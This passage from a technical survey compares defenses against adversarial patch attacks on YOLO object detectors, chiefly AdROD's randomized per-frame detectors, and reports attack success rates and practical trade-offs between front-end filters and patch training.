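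SAC lost only one point in this table, but Zheng and colleagues bypassed it easily. Liu and colleagues placed patches at random, often away from any object, while Zheng and colleagues attacked people and may also have used stronger attacks on the segmenter.

Zheng and colleagues found PAD and DIFFender relatively robust to adaptive attacks. They explain that PAD's large segmentation model makes gradients hard to use and that DIFFender's random noise disrupts the attacker's optimization. Both explanations call for caution, because unusable gradients can make a weak defense look strong and an attacker can average over the noise. Their explanation for Jedi is more reassuring, because lowering a patch's entropy to escape detection also makes the patch less effective.

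### AdROD: changing the detector for every frame

AdROD (Wu and colleagues, August 2026) combines several randomly generated detectors for each video frame instead of looking for the patch. It relies on the attacker not knowing which detectors the patch must fool.

Generating all the weights of a small YOLO from random noise would take a network with 635 million parameters. AdROD generates only a correction to each layer's weight matrix $\Theta$:

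$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA.$$

The matrix $B$ has only four columns and $A$ has only four rows, so for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the generator produces 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. This reduces the generator to about 10 million parameters. Its training loss penalizes similar weights, which keeps the detectors different from one another.

Different weights alone did not help much, so AdROD also shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block. The same random noise determines both the weights and the shuffling, and each detector is trained to handle images shuffled in its own way. So a patch optimised for normal images reaches each detector in a different scrambled form. The table shows how often a patch called SysAdv fooled the system on stop signs. In the last three rows, the system keeps every object that any of its ten detectors finds.

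| Version | Attack success | Clean AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLO | 72.8% | 56.2 |
| Ordinary YOLO with shuffled pixels | 83.4% | 13.2 |
| Different weights only | 61.3% | 54.4 |
| Shuffling only, with training | 49.8% | 47.6 |
| Both | 19.5% | 42.4 |

Keeping every detection lets in many false ones, so AdROD's continuous mode keeps only the confident detections and the ten uncertain ones on which the detectors disagree most. A patch tends to fool some of the detectors and not others, while an ordinary false detection looks similar to all of them. Merging the result with the ordinary YOLO's output brings clean AP50 back up to 54.1 and leaves the attack's success rate at 19.5%.

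The on-demand mode waits until a tracked object has vanished suddenly and stayed missing for three frames. It then generates detectors one at a time until one finds the object again. This fails if the patch hides the object from the start, because there is nothing to track.

Wu and colleagues compared the continuous mode with four front-ends. The table gives the success rate of each attack in percent.

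| Attack | No defense | LGS | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 28.7 | 15.3 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 17.2 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 8.8 |
| Traffic light, larger patch | 72.9 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 | 51.2 | 20.2 |
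| Car, fixed patch position | 91.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 24.7 |

A smooth version of the SysAdv patch made LGS and Jedi, which look for gradients or entropy, worse than no defense. SAC had no effect against it, and ObjectSeeker helped by only 8.8 points. However, smoothing nearly halved the patch's success on the undefended detector, and the ordinary SysAdv patch remained more dangerous for every defense in the table. SAC did very well against the square patches on people and the noisy square patches near traffic lights, which resemble its training data. ObjectSeeker did not help with cars, where the patch lies on the object.

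These patches were made to fool the undefended YOLO. Wu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on AdROD, where the attacker could generate detectors the same way but didn't know the noise used at run time. The best of these attacks raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%. When the attacker optimised a patch against ten generated detectors at once, it succeeded only 15.3% of the time. That patch fooled the undefended YOLO only 22.2% of the time, so the optimisation probably went badly, and a better attack might succeed more often.

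AdROD also helped in a third-party test with a different camera on a car moving at 20 km/h. Two patches that fooled the ordinary YOLO in 71.9% and 75.9% of frames fooled AdROD in 21.9% to 34.5%, depending on the patch and mode. In a driving simulator, cars using either mode never missed a patched stop sign at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, cars using the on-demand mode occasionally missed one because they reached the sign before the defense had switched on. AdROD protects only against patches that cause objects to be hidden, mislabelled or misplaced, not against those that make the detector report objects that aren't there.

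### Front-end, patch training or both

The direct comparisons favour different methods for different patches. In Liu and colleagues' COCO test, SAC beat patch training by 25.4 points under adaptive attack and by 8.8 on clean images. SAC also took far less computation, with about 11 hours of training, compared with 320 hours on ten graphics cards for patch training. However, the patch-trained detector didn't start from an adversarially pre-trained backbone. Such backbones later improved robustness a great deal, so a modern patch-trained detector would probably narrow the gap. In a separate test on 138 photographs of printed patches meant to make the detector report a chosen object, SAC reduced the success rate from 8.0% to 2.2%, but that is a change from only 11 photographs to 3.

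Wu and colleagues found, however, that adversarial training worked better than front-ends when the training matched the attack. Ordinary SysAdv patches on stop signs fooled the YOLO trained on stop-sign patches 19.0% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the best front-end. Square patches on people, which that YOLO had not trained on, fooled it 64.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for SAC.

A front-end is therefore the better choice if nobody can retrain the detector and the likely patches are small, conspicuous and beside the object. SAC and NutNet are the most practical of those tested because they are fast. Patch training adds no delay at run time and is the better choice if the pattern will cover much of the object, as clothing does. ObjectSeeker suits only applications that need a guarantee and can wait for it, such as checking stored images.

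Combining a front-end with an adversarially trained detector makes sense in principle, and Naseer and colleagues recommended placing an adversarially trained classifier behind the filter. A patch would then have to be inconspicuous enough to pass the front-end and strong enough to fool a robust detector. The smooth and natural-looking patches above show how much strength an attacker loses by avoiding notice. None of the comparisons above includes PBCAT behind a front-end, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A developer who tries this could also train the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks, as Liu and colleagues suggested, so that it learns to cope with the holes the front-end leaves.
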